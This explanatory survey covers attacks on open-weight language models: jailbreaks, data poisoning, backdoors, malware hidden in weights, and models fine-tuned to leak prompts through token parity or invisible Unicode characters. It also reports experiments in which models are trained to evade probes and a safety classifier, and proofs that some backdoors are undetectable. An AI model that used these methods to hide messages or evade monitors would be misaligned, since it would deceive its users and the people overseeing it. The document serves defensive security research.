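# Jailbreaks, data poisoning, backdoors and hidden data in the weights of open language models

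## Open-weight models and the four kinds of attack

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run, alter and republish. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that the most advanced open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months. Researchers have closely studied three attacks on open-weight models. A jailbreak makes a model comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse, data poisoning plants material in the text a model learns from, and a backdoor makes a model misbehave when a particular cue appears. A fourth attack, weight steganography, hides data, usually malware, in a model's files without changing the model's behaviour.

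Most of these models are not open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, though many people call them that. The definition requires a developer to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Most developers publish only the parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. This matters for security because someone who has only the parameters can examine them but can't search the training text for planted material.

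### What a weights file holds

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. A program then picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine which probabilities the function returns for a given sequence.

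A weights file is little more than those numbers in a row. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known model hub (a site where people share and download models), documents one such format, *safetensors*. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists every block of numbers with its name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. In the documentation's example, a block of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256 holds 4,096 weights in 8,192 bytes. The header doesn't describe what a block contributes to the model's behaviour, and the format doesn't check the values, so any string of bits of the right length will pass as a set of weights. This is a large part of why weights can be used to carry other data.

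With the older pickle format, loading a file could run any code its author had put there. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page presents the newer format as the remedy, because a file that holds only numbers has nothing to execute. This solves the loading problem, but the numbers could still encode data that another program on the same machine reads and acts on.

### From training to the user's machine

*MEASER* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of an open model into training, sharing and deployment. Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller dataset, for example to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers do this by showing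 the model good answers to copy (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding the better of its own answers (reinforcement learning). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats both as standard ways of adapting a pre-trained model. The developer then uploads the files to a model hub, and other people download them and deploy the model.

Many of those people change the weights first. Some fine-tune the model again on their own documents, usually with a parameter-efficient method. They freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra numbers, which the software converts into an increment and adds to the originals. The original weights stay unchanged on disk until someone permanently merges the two.

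The other common change is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether the model fits on one graphics card. The basic method turns a weight θ into the whole number round(θ/Λ) + Z, where Λ is a scaling factor and Z is an offset that lines up the range of the weights with the range of the whole numbers. With Λ = 0.02 and Z = 0, the weights 0.437 and 0.441 both become 22, so the model uses 0.44 for both and loses any information encoded in the difference between them.

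An attacker who plants something in a model before people download it has to account for both steps, because they change the model after the attacker's last access to it. For example, if quantization destroys a hidden file, the attack fails against anyone who quantizes the model.

Users who fine-tune a model can also upload the result for others to fine-tune. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe open models as the product of many rounds of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions. They regard such supply chains as more exposed to a single actor who inserts a harmful behaviour.

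### Refusal training

A model fresh from pre-training continues text, and it continues a request for burglary advice much as it would a request for a recipe. Developers therefore add refusal training during fine-tuning, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals and reward it for declining when it should. After this training, the tokens that open a refusal are much more likely to follow a harmful request than the tokens that open an answer. The knowledge needed for the answer mostly remains. Casper and colleagues note that what a model has learned in training is difficult to remove in practice. A jailbreak therefore only has to shift those probabilities back, without teaching the model anything new. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sums up the experimental record by calling fine-tuned safety behaviour shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone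 who holds the weights.

### The four attacks

In policy writing, "security of weights" usually means protecting them from theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, for instance, is about protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft by various kinds of attacker. Theft is not a concern for open-weight models, because their weights are already public. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, apply to AI a distinction from general information security between confidentiality, which means that outsiders can't get at the weights, and integrity, which means that nobody has secretly tampered with the weights or the training data. Poisoning, backdoors and hidden data are all failures of integrity. Jailbreaks are a form of misuse, since the person jailbreaking the model may have an intact copy.

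Suppose a model refuses to explain how to get into a locked car, but gives the explanation when a user presents the request as research for a crime novel. The user has jailbroken the model. Someone who has the weights can jailbreak it without a pretext, either by changing the decoding (the rule by which the program picks a token from the probabilities) or by fine-tuning the refusals away.

Data poisoning doesn't require access to the model. For example, a ladder manufacturer could flood public forums with posts calling its own brand the only safe one. If a developer's web crawler collects the posts for training, the model finished a year later might recommend the brand to anybody who asks about ladders.

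A free coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound code unless a file mentions a certain hospital chain, in which case it leaves out the password check. The chain's name is the trigger, the part of the input that activates the behaviour, and the missing check is the payload, the result the attacker wanted.

In a steganographic weight attack, the payload is a file hidden in the model's weights. For example, someone takes a popular chatbot, overwrites the least significant bits of a few million of its weights with the bytes of a spying program, and republishes it. The chatbot answers as it did before, because such small changes barely affect its outputs. The spying program does nothing until a separate piece of code, the loader, extracts the bits from the weights, reassembles the program and runs it. Tan and colleagues call the loader a "trigger", which can be confused with a backdoor's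 trigger, a piece of text in the model's input.

Poisoning and backdoors can overlap, though lists of threats often present them as alternatives. Poisoning is a way to change a model through its training data, while a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when triggered. The ladder posts as described are poisoning without a backdoor. If the manufacturer had worded them so that the model praised the brand only when a certain slogan appeared, they would also have planted a backdoor. A publisher can plant a backdoor without any poisoned data by editing the weights directly, though Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the main route. Text planted in training data can also enable jailbreaks. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator left text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and the text later let users bypass the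 model's refusals.

Tan and colleagues place poisoning and backdoors in the training phase, malware in the sharing phase and jailbreaks in the deployment phase, though they add that hidden malware can get in at any phase. The scheme suits a model with a single publisher but fits less well when a stranger downloads a model, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name, because training then takes place during the sharing phase.

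### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack produces the intended behaviour. It is easy to misread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined how researchers compute it for jailbreaks and found that it is actually the share of harmful requests on a list for which the attack obtained an answer. Some studies allow one try per request and others allow hundreds. If a single try has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The 392 comes from a published comparison in which one method had 392 sampled answers per request and a reported rate of 89%, while the other had one answer per request and a rate of 31%. Readers can't tell from those rates alone which method is better. The Second Key Update of the *International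 AI Safety Report* (2025) does give the number of tries, estimating that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when given 10 attempts. If every try had the same independent chance, that would be roughly 7% per try.

Studies also often use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that judge makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers truly defeat half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it overcounts successes on one and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The test requests can also be flawed. One large evaluation counted a request for tips on using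 adult dating apps as harmful, though answering it is hardly a failure.

Even a well-measured success rate means little unless the study also measures how the model behaves on ordinary inputs. A coding assistant that left the password check out of every program would score 100% as a backdoor, but users would notice the fault. Studies of backdoors therefore need to measure both the success rate with the trigger present and the model's behaviour without it. A model jailbroken by fine-tuning may comply with every request but be too muddled to be useful. For poisoning, the natural comparison is a model trained on clean data, which might have recommended the same product anyway. When the weights carry a hidden file, success means recovering the file intact, but Tan and colleagues also require that the model's normal performance doesn't suffer.

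### What open release changes

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, ban accounts, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues describe what happens to these controls once the weights are public. The developer can no longer see what anyone does with the model. Filters can ship alongside the weights, but users can choose not to run them. The safeguards trained into the weights remain, but users can remove them with further training.

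Most users lack the skill to strip a model's safeguards, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* why this offers little protection. A professional team needs to strip the safeguards only once, and after it posts the result, ordinary users can download a model that never refuses. They expect safeguards on the very largest models to last somewhat longer, since fine-tuning and running those models takes a lot of computing power. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose.

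A developer also cannot take back open weights once they are released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face and could not have been withdrawn in the same way. A hub can delete its copy, which deters many casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copies elsewhere survive. A publisher that discovers a backdoor in its own model can post a clean version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Some developers therefore delay releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.AI, cite the release of GLM-5.3, in which vetted security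 partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the full weights came last.

Openness also helps defenders. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself, test it with the same tools an attacker would use, and do the kinds of interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) that need direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But attackers have the same access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they may use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

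A reviewer can in principle find a malicious line in ordinary software by reading the code, but a model's weights are harder to inspect. Banerjee and Aarne stress that poisoned training examples become part of a model's learned behaviour and may leave no obvious trace. Defenders therefore have to run the model on test inputs, probe its internal activity or compute statistics over its weights, and each of these methods can miss what an attacker has planted.

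## How data hidden in weights differs from the other three attacks

A defender who suspects a downloaded model has to decide what to look for, and the sensible checks differ from one attack to another. Researchers set out what they are worried about in a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker knows and can alter, and what counts as success. Compared on these points, the four attacks look like this:

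| | Jailbreak | Data poisoning | Backdoor | Data hidden in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user, or someone who publishes a copy without refusals | Anyone whose text reaches the training data | A contributor of training data, or a publisher | Usually a publisher; possibly someone who breaks into a repository |
| At which stage | Deployment, or any time after download | Training, including later fine-tuning | Training, or any later point before the victim uses the model | Usually sharing |
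| What the attacker changes | The prompt, the decoding or the weights | The training text | The training data, the training procedure or the weights | The stored weights, plus the code that loads them |
| What sets the harm off | A harmful request | Ordinary use on the affected subject | An input that contains the trigger | A loader that extracts and runs the file |
| Who suffers | People the user harms with the answer | Users, and people who rely on the model's answers | Users whose inputs contain the trigger, and people who rely on the output | The owner of the computer that loads the model |
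| Which test could reveal it | Harmful requests, with and without known jailbreaks | A search of the training text, or a comparison with a cleanly trained model | Inputs with the trigger, if the tester can guess it; probes of internal activity | A review of the loading code, statistics over the weights, or a comparison with a trusted copy |

A dishonest publisher would distribute a model with a backdoor in much the same way as one with a hidden file. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) describes an attacker who passes off a malicious model as a fine-tuned or quantized copy of a trusted one, or who imitates a well-known organisation. It notes that unofficial publishers are common on model hubs, so malicious ones hardly stand out. The attacks differ more clearly in what sets off the harm, who suffers it and what a test can find.

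### Sorting attacks by stage

In *MEASER* (first posted as *SASER*), Tan and colleagues place poisoning and backdoors in the training phase, malicious files in the sharing phase and jailbreaks in the deployment phase. Hidden data fits any phase, and they call it "orthogonal" to the other attacks, so an attacker could combine it with any of them. They suspect that such combinations would be more dangerous, but leave the question to future work.

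Hidden data spans the phases mainly because the attack has several parts. The attacker writes the data into the weights during training or sharing, packs the loader in with the model's files, and relies on the loader to run at deployment. Tan and colleagues also separate two kinds of attacker. The model's provider already has the original weights and files, while an outsider has to reach them through a flaw in the repository or in the software that runs the model. Of the combinations they examine, they regard only one as practical, in which a provider adds both the data and the loader during sharing. That version can be assigned to a single phase, as an ordinary malicious file can.

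The other attacks don't fit the scheme neatly. Tan and colleagues treat jailbreaks as crafted prompts, but editing the refusals out of the weights is more like training than use. Backdoors are also hard to confine to one phase. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, lists pre-training, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as points of entry. It also lists in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The report also describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark whose attacks include steering the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. If backdoors can also enter at any stage, timing doesn't distinguish hidden data from them.

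Some attacks fit two categories. *bi-GRPO* (2025) draws the conventional distinction between jailbreaks, which use adversarial prompts that often need tuning case by case and don't persist between sessions, and backdoors, which use hidden triggers that an attacker embeds during training. It then studies a way of training in a backdoor whose effect is a jailbreak, so the attacker acts during training and the model's refusals fail at deployment. In BackdoorLLM's experiments, as the TrojAI final report summarises them, even backdoors with low success rates of their own could make jailbreaks considerably more successful.

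The scheme is more useful for working out when a defender can step in than for identifying the type of attack. A developer can screen training data, a hub can scan uploads, and a company running a model can filter prompts.

### Harm through the output and harm through the machine

Jailbreaks, data poisoning and backdoors all cause harm through the model's output, such as an answer it should have refused or a program without a password check. An attacker who hides a file in the weights uses them only as storage. The loader can extract and run the file before the model produces any tokens, and the harm is to the computer and the data on it.

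Hiding data in a model's weights need not change the model's behaviour. Wood and Stringer hide data in the order in which a layer's internal units appear in the file. This order doesn't affect what the layer computes, provided that each unit's connections move with it, so in exact arithmetic the altered model gives the same output as the original for every input. Computers round their results, however, and adding the same numbers in a different order rounds them slightly differently. When Wood and Stringer hid as much data as this method allows in Mistral 7B, its most likely next token still matched the original's at 98.7% of positions. Random reorderings with no message in them gave practically the same figure, so the small differences don't reveal that a message is present.

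Behavioural tests often miss backdoors too, because the tester doesn't know the trigger, but a lucky or thorough tester could find an input that exposes the backdoor. No input can expose data hidden in the order of the units. Methods that overwrite parts of the weights may make the model's answers somewhat worse if they hide a lot of data. A benchmark could detect the decline, but quantization and other legitimate modifications can cause one too.

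Hidden data and backdoors also respond differently to repair. Randomly reshuffling the units destroys a message stored in their order, and Wood and Stringer propose this as a defence. It would leave a backdoor in place, because it doesn't change the function the model computes. A user could therefore remove hidden data without finding out whether the model held any, and still have a model that misbehaves when triggered.

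Hidden data has its own weakness, because somebody has to get the loader onto the victim's machine and make it run. Wood and Stringer assume a small routine that runs when the model loads, for instance through the pickle format or through code packaged with the weights, and they treat its delivery as out of scope. An attacker who can arrange this can already run code on the machine, so hiding the payload in the weights helps conceal it but gives the attacker no new access.

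Hiding the payload in the weights still makes it harder to detect. The loader in their design contains no malicious bytes and nothing specific to the payload, only generic operations on the weights, so a scanner that searches for known malware would find code that looks like ordinary model handling. Wood and Stringer note that real attacks through compromised models have so far typically kept the payload in code and data outside the weights. Attackers may not have needed the extra concealment yet.

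The threat models differ in how much they assume the victim changes the model after downloading it. Wood and Stringer assume that the victim runs it without fine-tuning or quantization. Tan and colleagues give their attacker a harder task by including survival through quantization among the objectives. Their assumption is closer to ordinary practice because many users quantize their models.

### Messages hidden in a model's answers

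Several recent attacks are also called steganography but hide the message in the text a model writes. The best known, *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical attacker who fine-tunes a model to leak parts of its prompt, then publishes it as a tool for summarising documents or answering email. A company downloads the model and runs it on confidential material. The attacker reads the company's published reports, or writes to the company and waits for a reply, and decodes the secret from the wording. The attacker never needs access to the company's computers or to the prompts.

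Every token in a model's vocabulary has a number, and the model learns to send a 0 by picking an even-numbered token and a 1 by picking an odd-numbered one. A four-letter password is 32 bits in ASCII, so the first 32 tokens of an answer can carry it. Splitting the vocabulary into 2ⁿ groups would carry n bits per token but leave the model fewer tokens to choose from at each step. To build the training set, Meier and colleagues paired passwords with 100 ordinary requests and had a model write each answer under the odd–even constraint. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Ministral on about 405,000 such examples each.

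With familiar requests and new passwords, the fully fine-tuned Llama model transmitted the whole password 87.4% of the time, and Ministral 78.0%. A majority vote over three answers raised Ministral's figure to 97%. On unfamiliar requests, Llama got 97.1% of bits right but only 56.1% of whole passwords. If errors were independent across bits, 97.1% accuracy per bit would give only about 39% of whole passwords, so the errors must cluster in particular answers. When the password was inside a long passage, accuracy per bit fell further, from 96% to 71%, where guessing would get 50%.

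These figures depend a good deal on how the models are trained. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, trained models with the same odd–even code on similar requests, but with answers of only 32 tokens. They recovered whole passwords 41% of the time from a fully fine-tuned Llama model and 63% of the time from Ministral.

Meier and colleagues claim that their models can evade human detection, but their test supports this only weakly. Three annotators judged 200 single answers, half of them from a compromised model, and their majority verdict was right about 80% of the time. When shown a normal and a compromised answer side by side, they picked out the compromised one in 86% of cases for Ministral and 91% for Llama. Odd spelling and capitalization often revealed the compromised model, because the natural next token was sometimes in the wrong group. The annotators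 knew that some answers were compromised. An unsuspecting reader would surely catch fewer, but the experiment doesn't measure how many.

The channel is also fragile. Further fine-tuning on about 1,500 harmless examples cut the share of correct bits from 96% to 65% and left no password intact, and after 7,000 examples the output was no better than guessing. Paraphrasing an answer disrupts the code too. Hiding the data also reduced the model's ability, and the fully fine-tuned Ministral model lost 55.3% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

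TrojanStego is closer to a backdoor than to a file hidden in weights. The model has learned to encode secrets in its answers, but the weights don't contain the secret, which the victim supplies later in the prompt. The attacker decodes the text elsewhere, so no loader runs on the victim's machine. A tester who put made-up passwords into prompts and studied the answers could in principle discover the encoding. Meier and colleagues distinguish their attack from backdoors because backdoors are usually activated by rare inputs, whereas their model encodes during regular generation. But the models learned to respond to a labelled password in the prompt, and Westphal, Navaie and Rosas call that pattern a trigger.

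#### Harmful answers in invisible characters

*Invisible Safety Threat* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide harmful conversations inside harmless ones. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each written character, includes characters that take up no space on the screen but that a language model still receives as tokens. The attacker fine-tunes a model to read and write a code made of these characters, then sends it a harmless visible question with a harmful invisible one attached. The model answers the first in visible text and the second in invisible characters. About 99% of the fine-tuning data teaches the code with benign text, and the rest contains harmful exchanges already encoded, so a filter applied to the dataset finds nothing objectionable.

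Wan and colleagues tested three open-weight models and GPT-4.1, a closed model that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. For 520 harmful requests, the safety classifier Llama Guard rated every exchange safe in its encoded form. After decoding, it flagged 93.3% of GPT-4.1's exchanges as unsafe and between 94.6% and 96.4% of those from the open models. Llama Guard judged question and answer together, so these percentages don't measure how many answers were useful, and they acknowledge that some decoded answers were benign or off target. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 still refused every harmful request written in plain text. When a prompt contained the same harmful question in both plain and encoded form, the model often refused in its visible text while complying in the hidden text.

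The threat model makes much more sense for the closed model than for the open ones. OpenAI can inspect training data and watch conversations, so an attacker has a reason to deceive it. Someone running an open-weight model at home faces no such supervision and could remove the refusals without using a code. For the open models, Wan and colleagues had to simulate a monitor with Llama Guard. A more plausible open-weight victim would be a company that hosts a downloaded model for others and relies on a filter. Even then, the attack is easy to stop by deleting the invisible characters, although some have legitimate uses, or by penalising the model for repeating the same few tokens.

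In the table's terms, this is a disguised jailbreak by fine-tuning. The user is the attacker, and the harm comes from the model's answer.

#### Detecting models that leak their prompts

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas argue that comparing a model's output with that of the original model won't catch an attack like TrojanStego, because innocent fine-tuning also changes which words a model prefers, and a model can hide a lot of data without changing those preferences more than fine-tuning usually does. They also made the code harder to crack by dividing the vocabulary according to a secret random seed, because a classifier without any key could read TrojanStego's odd–even code perfectly.

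Their alternative is to use a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict something from the model's hidden states. If a model has been fine-tuned to transmit a password, the password should be easier to recover from its hidden states than from the original model's. In most of their tests, probes on the last layer predicted 95–100% of the bits correctly in fine-tuned models and about 60% in the originals. This kind of test requires access to the hidden states, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can get.

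The follow-up, *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), tests whether an attacker can defeat the probes. The researchers trained five open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters to leak secrets of any four printable characters, of which there are about 81 million. The models transmitted the complete secret in 37.5% to 61.5% of answers. A simple linear probe flagged four of the models and a small neural network flagged a different set of four, so the two probes together caught all five. The researchers then trained the models further, repeatedly refitting linear probes and penalising the models whenever those probes could recover the secret. Afterwards, all five models escaped both kinds of probe, even though the neural network had played no part in the training. They also leaked more reliably, with 58.2% to 79.2% of secrets arriving complete, while their average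 benchmark scores were 1.3 to 8.3 points below the original models'.

Both kinds of probe could again distinguish all five models from the originals once the researchers changed the test prompts. Their analysis suggested that an evasive model scrambles the secret together with incidental features of the prompt's wording, much as a password system mixes in random characters before storing a password. The new prompts shared one fixed sentence pattern and varied only in topic, which left little incidental wording to mix in.

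This result has two limits for defenders. The evasive models were trained only on varied prompts, so an attacker who expected the fixed pattern might prepare for it too. The researchers also set their 5% false-positive rate using unmodified base models, which doesn't show how often the probes would wrongly flag models fine-tuned for honest purposes. Those are the models a defender on a model hub most needs to recognize as harmless.

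None of this would help against a file hidden in the weights. The probes check for a secret while the model computes its answer from the prompt, and a stored file plays no part in that computation.

### How far surveys agree on terms

The most systematic survey of any of the four attacks is *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* by Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025). They searched abstracts and introductions for a broad set of keywords, kept 65 papers and recorded 34 traits of each. They included only attacks that interfere with a model's training or fine-tuning, which excludes prompt-based jailbreaks and files written into the weights after training. The review therefore covers poisoning and most backdoors well, but it doesn't assess how common or dangerous hidden data might be.

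Fendley and colleagues use the term "poisoning" broadly. In their typical case, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training data and the finished model misbehaves when the trigger appears, which many other researchers would call a backdoor. They treat poisoning without a trigger as a special case in which the "trigger" leaves the input unchanged. BackdoorLLM, as the TrojAI final report presents it, does the reverse and lists data poisoning as one of several ways to plant a backdoor. Both usages are coherent, but their counts of "poisoning attacks" can't be compared.

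Fendley and colleagues found that researchers use "poisoning" in two senses. Some mean only that the attacker supplies bad data, which the victim then uses to train a model. The review calls this data poisoning. Others also include cases in which the attacker controls the whole training process and hands over a finished model, which the review calls model poisoning. The difference is large for open-weight models because a data poisoner has to rely on the developer's training to pick up the planted behaviour, while an attacker who publishes a model can keep training it until it learns that behaviour.

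"Stealthiness" is used even more loosely. Fendley and colleagues cite some papers in which it means that poisoned text is hard to spot and others in which it means that the attacker poisons only a small share of the data. They distinguish the stealthiness of the poisoned input from that of the finished model, and treat the amount of poisoned data as a matter of efficiency. For Tan and colleagues, a stealthy attack gets past antivirus software and doesn't impair the model before the hidden file runs. Meier and colleagues mostly test whether human readers notice anything odd. Calling an attack stealthy therefore means little without specifying who or what it is meant to evade. "Payload" also varies in meaning. In work on hidden malware it is the program delivered to the victim's computer, while in work on TrojanStego it is the secret leaked from the victim.

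It can also be hard to decide which attacks count as jailbreaks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of how well benchmarks cover the known attacks on language models, separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. In a jailbreak the user addresses the model directly, while in prompt injection the attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or a file. GCG, which automatically searches for a string of text that makes a model comply, can produce a jailbreak, a prompt injection or merely an obfuscated request, so the audit classifies the method and each of its products separately.

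## What has been proved mathematically

A proof about these attacks needs more exact terms than "stealthy". Researchers mostly borrow theirs from cryptography, where a backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient test can do noticeably better than guessing whether a model has one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Such guarantees rest on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved that they are, but modern encryption depends on the same belief. (The symmetry that lets Wood and Stringer reorder a layer's units without changing its output needs no such assumption, and neither does the count of possible orders, which limits how much data they can hide.)

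### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test cases, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits. Formally, the attacker has two procedures. One produces a backdoored model h̃ and a key, and the other uses the key to turn any input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained model h.

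The strength of the proof depends on what the tester can see. For a black-box tester, who can only submit inputs and read outputs, the theorem holds for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and adds a routine that overrides the model's answer when the two match. A tester without the key can't find even one input on which the backdoored model h̃ and the original h differ. Seeing other people's altered inputs doesn't help, because each signature fits only its own message.

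Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to its weights and could notice the signature-checking routine, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide. Part of the guarantee still holds, because a tester who has found the routine can't produce an input that triggers it.

Their white-box theorem is much stronger but covers far fewer models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer that computes

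h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

The vectors gᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks like random noise but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction, which serves as the key. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the decision. A tester with the weights and the training data could detect the backdoor only by solving a problem at least as hard as the lattice problems behind post-quantum encryption. A similar result, under a different hardness assumption, holds for one-hidden-layer networks of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Unlike the signature backdoor, the cosine backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees both x and x′ can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

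The white-box theorem doesn't apply to language models, because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights could survive that training. They prove that an attacker can rewrite any finished network, adding one layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it. A signature backdoor could survive fine-tuning this way, but anyone who fine-tuned the model would notice that training had no effect.

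*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box guarantee to any neural network whose developer obfuscates it before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. The proof assumes a particularly strong kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes two programs look alike after rewriting if they were the same size and computed the same function. The attacker adds a check that only someone with the key can pass. Cryptography can make this check look like one that no input can pass. A model with an impassable check computes the same function as a clean model, so after obfuscation nobody can tell the backdoored model from a clean one.

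Language models pose a further difficulty because text has no insignificant digits to alter. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore hide the activating signal in the wording of the prompt, and assume that a suitable steganographic method exists. They call their constructions purely theoretical. Developers of open-weight models normally publish plain transformers (the architecture behind most language models), so an obfuscated network would stand out on a model hub.

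Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) come closer to real language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They compile cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights, according to Kaneko (2026) in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The resulting backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that a defender who has all the weights but not the key can't find an input that activates it, as long as the cryptography is secure. A login system can similarly check a password without storing it. The threat model is realistic, since a publisher controls the weights. But unelicitable is weaker than undetectable, because a defender might recognise circuitry that ordinary training wouldn't produce. A proof about the published weights also doesn't show that the circuit would still work after a user quantized or fine-tuned them.

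### What poisoned data cannot plant

All these constructions require control over the weights or the randomness of training. Kaneko proves that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot get the same protection. The theorem assumes that the rule for deciding whether an input is a trigger affects training only through the labels on the poisoned examples, and that those examples resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will operate. Suppose the attacker uses m labelled examples, and the finished model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly treats a share ε₀ of other inputs as triggers. A defender who has m labelled examples can run the same training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers, with an error rate of at most max(ε₀, ε₁).

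Poisoning can install V only if V is not hard to learn from examples, in which case a defender can learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single secret position, 10,000 triggers were enough for the attacker's models to tell triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, neither side's models did better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

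The hard part for a defender is getting the m labelled examples, because someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model usually knows of no triggers, let alone thousands. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem, so the theorem doesn't make poisoned backdoors easy to find. It does mean that a stranger who plants text on the web can't get cryptographic protection from the labels alone, while a dishonest publisher might get it by writing the weights directly.

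### Defending without finding the backdoor

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still catch it in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. The attacker picks a function f, receives a random trigger x\*, and then picks a function f\* that gives the wrong answer on x\* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f\* with the trigger, and must tell which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily.

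With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε, the fraction of answers the backdoor changes, is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender uses the suspect model's answers on random inputs to predict its answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the model's actual answer. For a class with a VC dimension of 7 billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in 7 billion. A long random trigger might be that rare, but the computation would be infeasible. Christiano and colleagues also prove, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation and related cryptography, that no efficient defence works for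 every function that a polynomial-size circuit can compute. A particular trained language model could still be easier to defend than the worst case.

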